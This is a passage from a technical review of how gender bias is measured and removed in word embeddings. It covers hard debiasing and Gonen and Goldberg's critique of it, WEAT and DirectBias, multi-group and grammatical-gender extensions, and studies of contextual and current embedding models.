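In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) looked for bias that remained after hard debiasing, using tests that don't rely on the gender direction. They argued that the procedure hides most of the bias, because words that previously leaned toward the same gender remain close to one another. After debiasing, "nurse" may be equally close to "she" and "he" but still have "receptionist" and "caregiver" as neighbors.

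In their first experiment, they took the 500 neutral words that had leaned most toward "she" before debiasing and the 500 that had leaned most toward "he". They then used k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby vectors, to split the 1,000 words into two clusters without any information about gender. The clusters matched the words' original leanings with 99.9% accuracy in the original embedding and 92.5% after debiasing. Chance would give about 50%.

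They then trained a classifier on 1,000 words that had leaned strongly male or female before debiasing, and had it predict which way 4,000 others had leaned. Its accuracy was 98.25% before debiasing and 88.88% after. In a third experiment, they counted how many of a word's nearest neighbors had leaned male before debiasing. The correlation between this count and the word's own original leaning fell only from 0.741 to 0.686, and for professions from 0.747 to 0.606.

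Simple arithmetic explains why so much remains. The dot product of two words is the sum of a part along $\vec{g}$ and a part in all other directions:

$$\vec{w}\cdot\vec{v}=(\vec{w}\cdot\vec{g})(\vec{v}\cdot\vec{g})+\vec{w}_\perp\cdot\vec{v}_\perp$$

Neutralizing removes the first part. Occupation words in the Google News embedding have an average gender component of about 0.08, ignoring sign, so for two typical ones the first part is 0.08 × 0.08, or less than 0.01. Even for two words that lean very strongly, with components of 0.3, it is only 0.09, so most similarities hardly change. Bolukbasi and colleagues presented this as a strength, since the debiased embedding still solved 57.0% of the questions in a standard analogy test, the same as before. But keeping nearly all the similarities also means keeping those that stereotypes helped to create.

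The 2016 paper did recognize this problem, under the name *indirect bias*. Its example is the direction from "football" to "softball", where "receptionist" and "bookkeeper" were among the five occupations closest to the softball end. To measure how much gender contributes to the similarity of two words, the researchers calculated what fraction of it disappears when the gender component does:

$$\beta(w,v)=\frac{\vec{w}\cdot\vec{v}-\dfrac{\vec{w}_\perp\cdot\vec{v}_\perp}{\|\vec{w}_\perp\|\,\|\vec{v}_\perp\|}}{\vec{w}\cdot\vec{v}}$$

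For "receptionist" and "softball", the result was 67%. But hard debiasing leaves the two words with no gender component to remove, so β is 0 and this measure too must show complete success. The example itself is less clear-cut, because "receptionist" dropped out of the top five after debiasing but "bookkeeper" only moved from second place to fourth.

The 92.5% doesn't measure the proportion of bias that remains, because words also cluster by topic. The words that had leaned most toward "he" include "rookie", "training camp" and "journeyman", and those that had leaned most toward "she" include "bra", "mums" and "breastfeeding". Sports words would cluster even in an embedding with no trace of gender, because they occur in the same articles. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) makes a similar point about single words: "carpenter" may be closer to "strong"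 than to "emotional" for reasons other than gender. Gonen and Goldberg didn't run the same experiment on a direction unrelated to gender, which would have shown how much clustering to expect from topics alone.

Their result still seriously weakens the claim that debiasing worked, whatever caused the clusters. They worried less about stereotyped analogies, which they called "party tricks", than about programs that use embeddings to make decisions. A program that sorts résumés could learn to favor words that men use more often, without relying on "he" or "she". The classifier experiment suggests that it could learn this from debiased vectors almost as well as from the originals.

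Later methods are designed to remove more. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) describes one of them, iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors, removes the directions the classifier relies on, and repeats the process. This removes many more directions than one, but it targets only what a linear classifier can detect, and Gonen and Goldberg's classifier was nonlinear.

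### When removing a direction provably works

Ethayarajh and colleagues defend the basic idea of hard debiasing. They prove that, under certain conditions, removing gender directions from a word's vector has the same effect as training the embedding on unbiased text.

The proof starts from the table of co-occurrence statistics that skip-gram approximates with dot products of word vectors and neighbor vectors. Under the conditions of the theorem, each neighbor vector is the corresponding word vector multiplied by a constant λ. The difference between w's entries for "she" and "he" is therefore

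$$M_{w,\text{she}}-M_{w,\text{he}}=\lambda\,\vec{w}\cdot(\overrightarrow{\text{she}}-\overrightarrow{\text{he}})$$

Removing the component of w along she − he makes the right side zero. The new vector then corresponds to a table in which w is associated equally with both pronouns, and that is their definition of unbiased text. The guarantee comes with these conditions:

- The embedding must reproduce the table without error.
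- Nobody may scale the word vectors to length 1 beforehand, because their lengths carry information about the table.
- The program must remove every direction that the differences between the chosen gender pairs span, rather than just their main component.
- The result covers only the chosen pairs.

Hard debiasing as Bolukbasi and colleagues applied it doesn't meet the first three, because the Google News embedding is an imperfect fit and the procedure scales the vectors and removes a single direction. Equalizing makes up for part of this, because it makes the two words in each equalized pair differ only in the direction removed from neutral words.

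Ethayarajh and colleagues say the fourth condition may explain Gonen and Goldberg's findings. A word debiased with respect to "man" and "woman" is not necessarily neutral between "policeman" and "policewoman", because the difference between those two vectors may point in a different direction.

But even a complete set of gender pairs would leave some clusters in place, because the theorem deals only with a word's associations with gendered words. If a newspaper randomly swapped "she" and "he", and every other such pair, in all its articles, "nurse" would be equally common near both pronouns. It would still occur near "caregiver" and "hospital", and in contexts similar to those of "receptionist". The text would be unbiased by the theorem's definition, but an embedding trained on it could still have the clusters that Gonen and Goldberg found. The proof and the experiments are compatible because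 they use different definitions of bias.

### Scores for single words

Instead of counting pairs, one can score each occupation separately by its projection on the she–he direction, which needs no raters. These projections had a correlation of 0.51 with the crowd's stereotype ratings. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the projections in the Google News embedding with those in a GloVe embedding trained on web pages, and found a rank correlation of 0.81. This is good evidence that the pattern isn't peculiar to Google News or to word2vec. It doesn't show that the two embeddings are equally biased, because a rank correlation compares only the order of the occupations. The correlation would be 1 even if every occupation leaned twice as far in one embedding as in the other.

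To get a single number for an embedding, the researchers averaged over a set N of words that ought to be neutral:

$$\text{DirectBias}_c=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w\in N}\left|\cos(\vec{w},\vec{g})\right|^{c}$$

The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. With c = 1, the formula gives the average size of the gender component. With c = 0, any nonzero component counts as 1, which might suit uses like college admissions, where even a slight gender preference is unacceptable. The formula uses absolute values so that words that lean toward women don't cancel out words that lean toward men.

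For 327 occupations, DirectBias with c = 1 was 0.08. The paper presents this as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component, but gives no baseline. Random vectors in 300 dimensions would average about 0.046, more than half the measured value. The baseline for real word vectors may be higher still, because they aren't spread evenly in all directions. The average also doesn't show how much occupations differ. "Nurse", for example, has a far larger gender component than most.

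Unlike the share of stereotyped pairs, DirectBias would halve if every gender component were halved. But it is no better as a test of hard debiasing, because that procedure sets every term in the DirectBias sum to 0.

Schröder and colleagues proved that DirectBias is comparable but not trustworthy. In their counterexample, the differences between the words in two gender pairs point the same way along one direction, but point opposite ways, and more strongly, along another. Principal component analysis picks the second direction, so DirectBias gives the maximum score to a word that is equally similar to both groups and 0 to a word that is strongly biased. This happens only when the pairs' differences are more opposed than aligned. Those of the ten gender pairs in the Google News embedding are too closely aligned for the problem to be severe there.

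### WEAT

The most widely used measure is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in 2017. It compares two sets of target words, such as science words X and arts words Y, with two sets of attribute words, such as male words A and female words B. Each target word w first gets a score of its own:

$$s(w,A,B)=\underset{a\in A}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(\vec{w},\vec{a})-\underset{b\in B}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(\vec{w},\vec{b})$$

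The effect size is the difference between the average scores of the two target sets, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores:

$$d=\frac{\underset{x\in X}{\text{mean}}\,s(x,A,B)-\underset{y\in Y}{\text{mean}}\,s(y,A,B)}{\underset{w\in X\cup Y}{\text{std}}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

The effect size ranges from −2 to 2. A permutation test estimates how often a random division of the target words would give a difference at least as large as the one observed.

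Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, partly because cosine similarity is sensitive to word frequency and partly because WEAT divides by the standard deviation. If each target set contains one word, the standard deviation is always half the difference between the two words' scores, so the effect size is 2 or −2 however small the difference is. With "masculine" and "feminine" as attributes, "door" was only 0.021 more male than "curtain", but the effect size was 2, the maximum. With "woman" and "man", "door" was the more female word, again with an effect size of 2.

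In both cases the p-value was 0, but this means little because two target words can be divided in only two ways. WEAT's standard gender tests use eight words per set, which allows 12,870 divisions, so the door example exaggerates the problem for ordinary use. But dividing by the standard deviation is a problem with longer lists too. If every word's lean were half as strong, the numerator and denominator would both halve, and the effect size would stay the same. The ranked list of pairs has the same weakness.

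Schröder and colleagues showed that the effect size also fails the requirement of trustworthiness, because it can be 0 even when individual words are biased. This happens, for example, when the science words and the arts words lean toward men to the same degree. An earlier analysis, *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021), concludes that WEAT can indicate bias but can't quantify it.

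As an indicator of bias, WEAT detected associations that the generated pairs missed. Gonen and Goldberg ran three WEAT tests on the hard-debiased embedding, using first names such as Amy and John instead of words like "girl" and "brother". Women's names were still more closely associated with family and the arts, and men's with careers, mathematics and science. All three results were statistically significant, although the result for science and arts was only barely so (p = 0.047).

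| Measure | What researchers must supply | Result after hard debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of stereotyped pairs | a seed pair and human raters | 6%, all with exempted words |
| DirectBias | a gender direction and a list of neutral words | 0 by construction |
| WEAT with first names | four word lists | three significant associations |
| Clustering by former leaning | the original embedding | 92.5% accuracy |

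The measures aren't directly interchangeable. *WEFE* (Badilla, Bravo-Marquez and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library created partly because different measures require mostly incompatible word lists and produce mostly incompatible scores. Users have downloaded the library more than 42,000 times. It still offers hard debiasing, but none of the six measures listed in the article counts generated analogies.

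### Do embedding scores predict bias in applications?

Bolukbasi and colleagues worried about embeddings because other programs use them. They imagined a search engine that looks for computer science students at a university where the students' web pages are identical except for the names. If the embedding places "computer programmer" closer to John than to Mary, John's page could rank higher. They didn't test this on a search engine or any other application.

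Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether WEAT scores predict such effects in two applications. One was coreference resolution, which involves identifying whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", "she" refers to the farmer, but a biased program may link it to the nurse. The other was detecting hate speech, in English and Spanish.

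The researchers trained word2vec embeddings and fastText embeddings, which also use parts of words. They then made each embedding more or less biased, either by removing selected sentences from the training text or by moving stereotypical word combinations closer together or further apart after training. For each version, they measured WEAT, trained the application and compared its precision and recall across groups. If WEAT reliably indicated bias in the application, embeddings with higher scores should have produced larger gaps between groups.

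Across hundreds of models, WEAT scores had no reliable relationship with bias in applications. Coreference with word2vec showed a moderate positive correlation, the strongest result, but coreference with fastText showed none. For English hate speech, recall gaps rose with WEAT when the researchers had altered the finished embedding, but fell with WEAT when they had altered the text. For gender bias in Spanish, no condition gave a positive correlation. Coreference may have worked best because its test sentences and the WEAT lists both contain common career words. An embedding score may be informative when it measures nearly the same associations that the application uses.

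The study did not include generated pairs, so the evidence against using the share of stereotyped pairs to predict harm is indirect. But WEAT lets researchers choose words that matter for an application, while the pair generator returns whatever ranks highest, including the pair cupcakes and pizzas. The researchers also left out hard debiasing because, given Gonen and Goldberg's results, they expected it to change WEAT scores superficially without changing the applications' bias.

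Researchers have recently examined the same question in large language models, with mixed results. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models on Chilean surnames that suggest high or ordinary social status. When forced to guess, most models strongly associated the elite surnames with prestigious schools and universities. The models then scored otherwise identical applicants for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid, and the surnames made little difference. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, 62 percentage points, but its decisions hardly differed between the two groups of surnames. Across the models, the correlation between association and decisions was 0.20 (p = 0.63). Eight models are too few to rule out a real relationship, and the study concerned class rather than gender.

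Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, intervened instead of looking for a correlation. They retrained three language models to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities as answers to questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan. In Llama, the gap between the stereotypical and the opposite answer fell from 0.56 to 0.06. They then trained the models to predict people's income, employment or credit risk and measured how much the predictions differed by gender. This difference shrank in 23 of 27 comparisons.

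Many of the gains were small. In Llama's income predictions, the difference between women and men in the rate of positive predictions fell only from 0.308 to 0.303. On the credit data, one of Llama's fairness gaps rose from 0.130 to 0.240. Still, the study is the best evidence here that changing a model's associations can make its decisions fairer. It isn't evidence that hard debiasing works, because retraining can alter the whole model, whereas hard debiasing removes one direction from a table of vectors.

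Some of the disagreement may come from the measures. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) points out that earlier studies used one measure for the model and a different one for the task, so a weak correlation could mean either that the bias didn't carry over or that the two measures didn't match. Using the same measure for both, the study found that biases in language models can carry over to the tasks people prompt them to do. The share of stereotyped analogies would be hard to test this way, because a program that ranks résumés or resolves pronouns doesn't produce a list of word pairs for comparison.

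## Does the method work with other seed words, other languages and newer models?

The pair generator requires two seed words at opposite ends of a relation, and the difference between their vectors must capture that relation and little else. Each word must also have exactly one vector. Gender in English news text meets these conditions unusually well, but they are harder to meet for race and religion, for languages such as Spanish, and for current language models.

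### Softball, football and race

The scoring formula can be applied to any pair of seed words, gendered or not, but the analogy lists that Bolukbasi and colleagues published all come from "she" and "he". For two other pairs, they only projected a list of occupations onto the difference between the word vectors, which ranks single words rather than generating analogies.

One of these pairs was "softball" and "football". The five occupations closest to the softball end were pitcher, bookkeeper, receptionist, registered nurse and waitress, while the football end included footballer, businessman and maestro. The researchers' measure of indirect bias attributed 67% of the link between "receptionist" and "softball" to gender, compared with 42% for "maestro" and "football" and 20% for "bookkeeper" and "softball". The share was close to zero for "pitcher" and "footballer", which name players of the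 two sports. The ranking therefore reflects both the sports themselves and the gender of the people who play them, and it doesn't show which of these placed a given word near one end.

Some words will also appear at the ends of a ranking for no clear reason. After hard debiasing, "investigator" was fifth at the softball end and "cleric" second at the football end. Some words have to be at the ends of any ranking, so a surprising word there isn't necessarily evidence of a hidden association.

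The other pair was "minorities" and "whites". The occupations closest to "whites" were parliamentarian, advocate, deputy, chancellor, legislator and lawyer. Those closest to "minorities" were butler, footballer, socialite and crooner. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this a strong racial stereotype, but they give no scores or crowd ratings for it. They also didn't try a second seed pair for race, whereas they compared "she" and "he" with nine other pairs. The two words differ in more than race, since "minorities" can refer to religious or linguistic groups, and "whites" can refer to egg whites or cricket clothes.

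Generating pairs would also be harder with these seeds, because English has many close pairs that differ in gender, such as waitress and waiter, but few that differ in race. A list of 150 would have to consist mostly of looser matches, with no pairs like queen and king to reassure readers that the direction is the right one.

### More than two groups

Religion has no natural pair of opposites. With "christian" and "muslim" as seeds, the program can place a word between those two religions, but it has no way to register a link with Judaism. Running it once for each pair of religions adds less than one might expect, because the three differences cancel out:

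$$(\overrightarrow{\text{christian}}-\overrightarrow{\text{muslim}})+(\overrightarrow{\text{muslim}}-\overrightarrow{\text{jew}})+(\overrightarrow{\text{jew}}-\overrightarrow{\text{christian}})=0$$

Any two of a word's three leanings, measured on these unscaled differences, determine the third. Three groups need a plane instead of a line, and each further group can add another dimension.

Non-binary genders don't fit a she–he line either. A word that journalists use mainly about non-binary people might have a projection of zero, but so might a word with no link to gender, such as "Thursday", and the score can't distinguish the two. Using "they" as an extra seed wouldn't solve this in an embedding with one vector per word, because that vector would mostly reflect the plural "they".

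Manzini and colleagues, whose reversed query about race produced a misleading title, adapted the debiasing procedure to several groups:

1. Choose several sets of words, each with one word for every group.
2. Subtract the set's average vector from each of its members.
3. Apply principal component analysis to all the results together and keep the first few components.

The program then removes these components from the words that should be neutral. With two words in each set, this is the same calculation that Bolukbasi and colleagues used for gender. They had already written their procedure for sets of any size, with race and religion in mind, so the main advance was to test it.

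With several groups, the components no longer have a named group at each end. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that they can measure the size of a word's bias but can't find the most extreme words for each group. The pair generator needs a named group at each end, and they offer no version of it for several groups. They generated their analogies from three-word queries instead.

To test the debiasing, they measured the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between words for the groups, such as "church", "synagogue" and "mosque", and words that shouldn't be linked with them, such as "violent". A distance of 1 means no similarity. The last column shows soft debiasing, a gentler procedure from the 2016 paper designed to preserve the similarities between words.

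| Bias | Before | Hard debiasing | Soft debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.623 | 0.700 | 0.747 |
| Race | 0.892 | 0.925 | 0.985 |
| Religion | 0.859 | 0.934 | 0.894 |

Every value moved toward 1, but the measure does not compare the groups with one another. Suppose "mosque" is 0.80 away from "violent" and "church" is 0.90 away. If debiasing moves both 0.10 further, the average improves but the difference between the religions stays the same. Manzini and colleagues also repeated one of Gonen and Goldberg's tests and found that words with similar biases still clustered together, although removing more components reduced the clustering.

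### Languages in which the moon is feminine

The word for "moon" is feminine in Spanish (*la luna*) and the word for "sun" is masculine (*el sol*), while in German the genders are reversed. Articles and adjectives have to agree with the noun, so *luna* appears with many of the same feminine forms as the Spanish words for "woman" and "sister". Training can therefore move *luna* toward the female side even if nobody thinks of the moon as a woman.

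In *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, McCurdy and Serbetçi (2020) measured the size of this effect. They trained word2vec on film and television subtitles in four languages and used WEAT. For vectors of length 1, a word's WEAT score is its dot product with the difference between the average male vector and the average female vector, so WEAT also relies on a difference between seed-word vectors.

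In German and Spanish, masculine nouns were closer to male words and feminine nouns to female words, with an effect size of 1.9 out of a possible 2. The stereotype linking men with careers and women with family was weaker and not statistically significant (0.85 in German and 1.0 in Spanish). It was significant in English (1.6) and in Dutch (1.0), whose two grammatical genders don't separate masculine from feminine nouns. These embeddings were trained on fewer than 3 million words per language, compared with 100 billion for Google News, so the weak results for German and Spanish don't show that those languages lack the stereotype.

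McCurdy and Serbetçi nearly eliminated the effect of grammatical gender by reducing every word in the text to its dictionary form before training. But this also removes real information about gender. In the English and Dutch texts, for example, they merged the gendered pronouns into one form.

In *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?*, Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019) found that nouns of the same grammatical gender lie closer together than nouns of different genders, and that debiasing a finished embedding doesn't undo this. Neutralizing the gender signals in the surrounding words during training worked and improved the embeddings, but it required careful use of software that analyzes each language's word forms.

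#### Two gender directions

In *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (2019), Zhou, Shi and colleagues, including Kai-Wei Chang, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, tried to separate grammatical gender from gender in meaning in Spanish and French fastText vectors without retraining them. They found the direction for meaning by applying principal component analysis, as in English, to pairs such as *mujer* (woman) and *hombre* (man). For grammatical gender, they computed the direction that best separates about 3,000 masculine nouns from about 3,000 feminine ones. This second direction predicted a noun's grammatical gender correctly 92% of the time in Spanish and 83% in French.

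The cosine between the two directions was 0.389, which is an angle of 67 degrees. They overlap because *mujer* is feminine in both senses. Zhou and colleagues therefore subtracted the overlap:

$$\vec{d}_s=\vec{d}_{\text{pairs}}-(\vec{d}_{\text{pairs}}\cdot\vec{d}_g)\,\vec{d}_g$$

Here $\vec{d}_g$ is the grammatical direction, and $\vec{d}_s$ is what remains of the female–male direction after the subtraction, which removes about 15% of that direction's squared length. In a Spanish sample, most nouns for objects, such as "map" and "spoon", had projections near zero on $\vec{d}_s$.

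Languages with grammatical gender also need a different definition of bias. In English, "nurse" is biased if its vector is closer to "she" than to "he". In Spanish, *enfermera* (female nurse) should be closer to the words for women and *enfermero* (male nurse) to the words for men, so Zhou and colleagues compared how far the two forms were from the neutral point. They found that feminine forms of occupations were further from it than masculine ones. This may have less to do with stereotypes than with the convention that the masculine form can also refer to a mixed group or to the profession in general. Equal distances wouldn't prove much either, since a newspaper could mention female nurses far more often than male ones and still produce vectors equally far from the neutral point.

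Their remedy removes the remaining gender component from nouns for objects and shifts the masculine and feminine forms of each occupation until they are equally far from the neutral point. In the most thorough version, they first debiased an English embedding and aligned the Spanish or French one with it. The difference between the two forms' associations fell from 3.69 to 0.31 in Spanish and from 2.34 to 0.24 in French, and shifting alone reduced it to the same values. Some drop was inevitable because the procedure makes the forms symmetrical along a direction very similar to the one the test uses.

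Their other test used analogies with known answers. For example, "good is to doctor as *buena* is to ?" should return *doctora*, because *buena* is the feminine form of "good" in Spanish. The program searches for the Spanish word closest to doctor − good + *buena*. Zhou and colleagues ran 406 such queries for Spanish and scored each one 1 if the right word came first, 1/2 if it came second, 1/3 if third, and so on.

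| Average score | Feminine occupations | Masculine occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish, original | 0.207 | 0.694 |
| Spanish, after the full remedy | 0.345 | 0.640 |
| French, original | 0.166 | 0.655 |
| French, after the full remedy | 0.313 | 0.639 |

The work on the English vectors did help here. Shifting alone reduced the Spanish gap only from 0.49 to 0.43, while the full remedy reduced it to 0.29. The program still found masculine forms much more easily. This is better evidence than "man is to doctor as woman is to ?" because it is clear what an unbiased program would return.

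#### Teachers and miners in Slovene

Ulčar, Supej and colleagues (2021), in *Slovene and Croatian word embeddings in terms of gender occupational analogies*, used the same advantage on a larger scale. Slovene has a masculine and a feminine word for most occupations, such as *učitelj* and *učiteljica* for "teacher". They collected 234 of these pairs and used 3CosAdd to get from each word to its counterpart. They generally got the best results when they averaged the differences between the words in about a dozen gender pairs, instead of using only "man" and "woman", and treated all the inflected forms of a word as one.

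They report accuracy as a percentage of the words that each embedding contains. Converting the percentages back to counts changes the picture considerably.

| Slovene embedding | Feminine to masculine | Masculine to feminine |
|---|---|---|
| fastText (CLARIN.SI) | 183 of 218 (84%) | 178 of 234 (76%) |
| word2vec | 106 of 156 (68%) | 94 of 231 (41%) |
| ELMo, middle layer | 68 of 75 (91%) | 69 of 181 (38%) |

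The program finds similar numbers of correct job titles in both directions, so the gender step works about equally well both ways. The percentage correct is much lower for women's titles mostly because many of the feminine words are missing from ELMo's vocabulary. It contains only 75 of them, so the program could never have got more than 75 right. Some of the missing words are for jobs stereotypically associated with the other gender, such as the feminine words for "carpenter" and "auto mechanic" and the masculine counterparts of "seamstress" and "cosmetician".

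The exclusion rule does no harm in this task, because the query word is never the right answer. Without the rule, the Slovene word2vec embedding returned the query word 48% of the time.

However, a correct answer reveals little about stereotypes, because it shows only that the program can change a noun's gender, and spelling may be enough for that. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025) point out in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* that anyone can complete "try is to trying as zoop is to ?" without knowing what "zoop" means. Because fastText uses parts of words, it may learn that adding *-ica* often makes a Slovene noun feminine.

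Stereotypes appear mainly in the wrong answers. For "man is to miner as woman is to ?", the word2vec embedding's answers included the Slovene words for "Barbie", "witch", "doll", "prostitute", "princess" and "stripper". If the feminine word for "miner" is missing from the vocabulary, that would explain why the program returned other words, but not why it returned these. The study leaves out non-binary forms. Some Slovene writers use an underscore for them, as in *učitelj_ica*, and the program discards words with non-alphabetic characters.

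### When a word has many vectors

ELMo and later language models compute a new vector for a word each time it occurs, based on the rest of the sentence. "Nurse" gets one vector in "the nurse took his coat" and another in "she had to nurse the baby". This separates a word's senses, but it means the pair generator has no fixed set of vectors to search. The ELMo row in the table shows one way around this problem.

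Ulčar and colleagues built such a table by averaging each word's vectors over its occurrences in Wikipedia. The gender step still worked on the averaged vectors, leading to the right word for 68 of the 75 feminine occupations. Other researchers place each word in a few standard sentences, or give the model the word on its own.

Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, used BERT-style language models to compute vectors for almost 6,000 nouns for inanimate things in each of Spanish and French. They compared vectors from short, neutral sentences that merely mention the noun with vectors from natural sentences in Wikipedia. The simplest way to find a grammatical gender direction, subtracting the average feminine vector from the average masculine one, worked better than the method that Zhou and colleagues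 had used.

With the neutral sentences, removing this direction eliminated 96–99% of the gender gap between masculine and feminine nouns. It left 76–92% of the gap between occupation words such as *actor* and *actriz*. So these models also largely separate grammatical gender from the gender of people. (One of the paper's formulas measures the gap along the very direction that the program has just removed, which would always give zero. The reported figures probably use a separate female–male direction, which the paper mentions elsewhere.)

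Xiao and Li conclude that neutral sentences give the best direction. Neutral sentences removed slightly more of the grammatical gap than Wikipedia sentences in all six combinations of language and model. But Wikipedia sentences did better in three of the six on the researchers' main measure, which also counts how much of the occupation gap remains. The differences were small, at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

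A single direction may still miss much of what a model has learned about gender. *Is She Even Relevant?* cites an objection from 2020 that gender information is spread over hundreds of directions. A seed difference can still rank words, but a word that leans toward neither seed may carry gender information in other directions.

#### Current embedding models

The broadest recent test of a seed difference appears in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, November 2026). The paper covers 12 models, from word2vec and BERT to Qwen3 Embedding and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. Guilbeault and Desikan gave each model single words and phrases without a surrounding sentence. For each model, they averaged the differences of five seed pairs (man/woman, him/her, he/she, male/female and boy/girl) and computed the cosine between this average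 and each of 103,428 English words and phrases.

They then compared these gender scores with people's ratings of how concrete each term is. In all 12 models, more abstract terms tended to have more masculine scores. The correlation between masculinity and concreteness averaged −0.17 and ranged from −0.07 to −0.23. On a scale from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), the most feminine tenth of the terms averaged 3.42 and the most masculine tenth averaged 2.83.

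The agreement among such different models is impressive, but the relationship is weak. A correlation of −0.17 accounts for about 3% of the variation. For single words, the average correlation was −0.09, which accounts for less than 1%. One model showed a small effect in the opposite direction. Abstractness can therefore explain very little of the pair generator's results, although some published pairs, such as "beauty" and "grandeur", might seem to fit the pattern.

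Guilbeault and Desikan also used the gender scores to study word associations, in which people and language models were given a cue word and asked for the first words that came to mind. Abstract cues drew more masculine responses than concrete ones from both people and models. When responses were scored with OpenAI's embedding, the correlation between a cue's concreteness and the masculinity of the responses was −0.21 for people, −0.28 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and −0.35 for Llama 3. The result depends somewhat on which embedding is used for scoring. Of 60 combinations of respondents and embeddings, 51 gave a significant result in the expected direction and three gave the reverse, all with ConceptNet Numberbatch, which is based partly on a database rather than on text alone.

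These are projections again, and the study doesn't generate any word pairs. Anyone could run the pair generator on vectors from a current model, but they would need to reconsider the distance threshold. In a model where most words have a cosine above 0.5 with one another, the original threshold would exclude almost nothing, and the program might again match many words with an extreme word such as "her".

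#### Tests of what models write

Researchers can also test a language model's behavior instead of examining its vectors, for example with coreference tests, which have long been in use. *Is She Even Relevant?* cites two studies in which systems resolved pronouns more often in line with gender stereotypes than against them.

*Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) examines how stereotyped attributes shift the gender balance in stories that language models write. For 19 of 24 attributes, the balance in most models' stories shifted in the direction that psychological research would predict.

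*Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) describes a test in which researchers changed the gender cues in essays and compared the feedback from six models. They also asked for new feedback on 300 unaltered essays, to see how much a model's answers vary when the gender cues stay the same. The researchers found that the models handled explicit mentions of gender differently from implicit cues, and that bias persisted with implicit cues.
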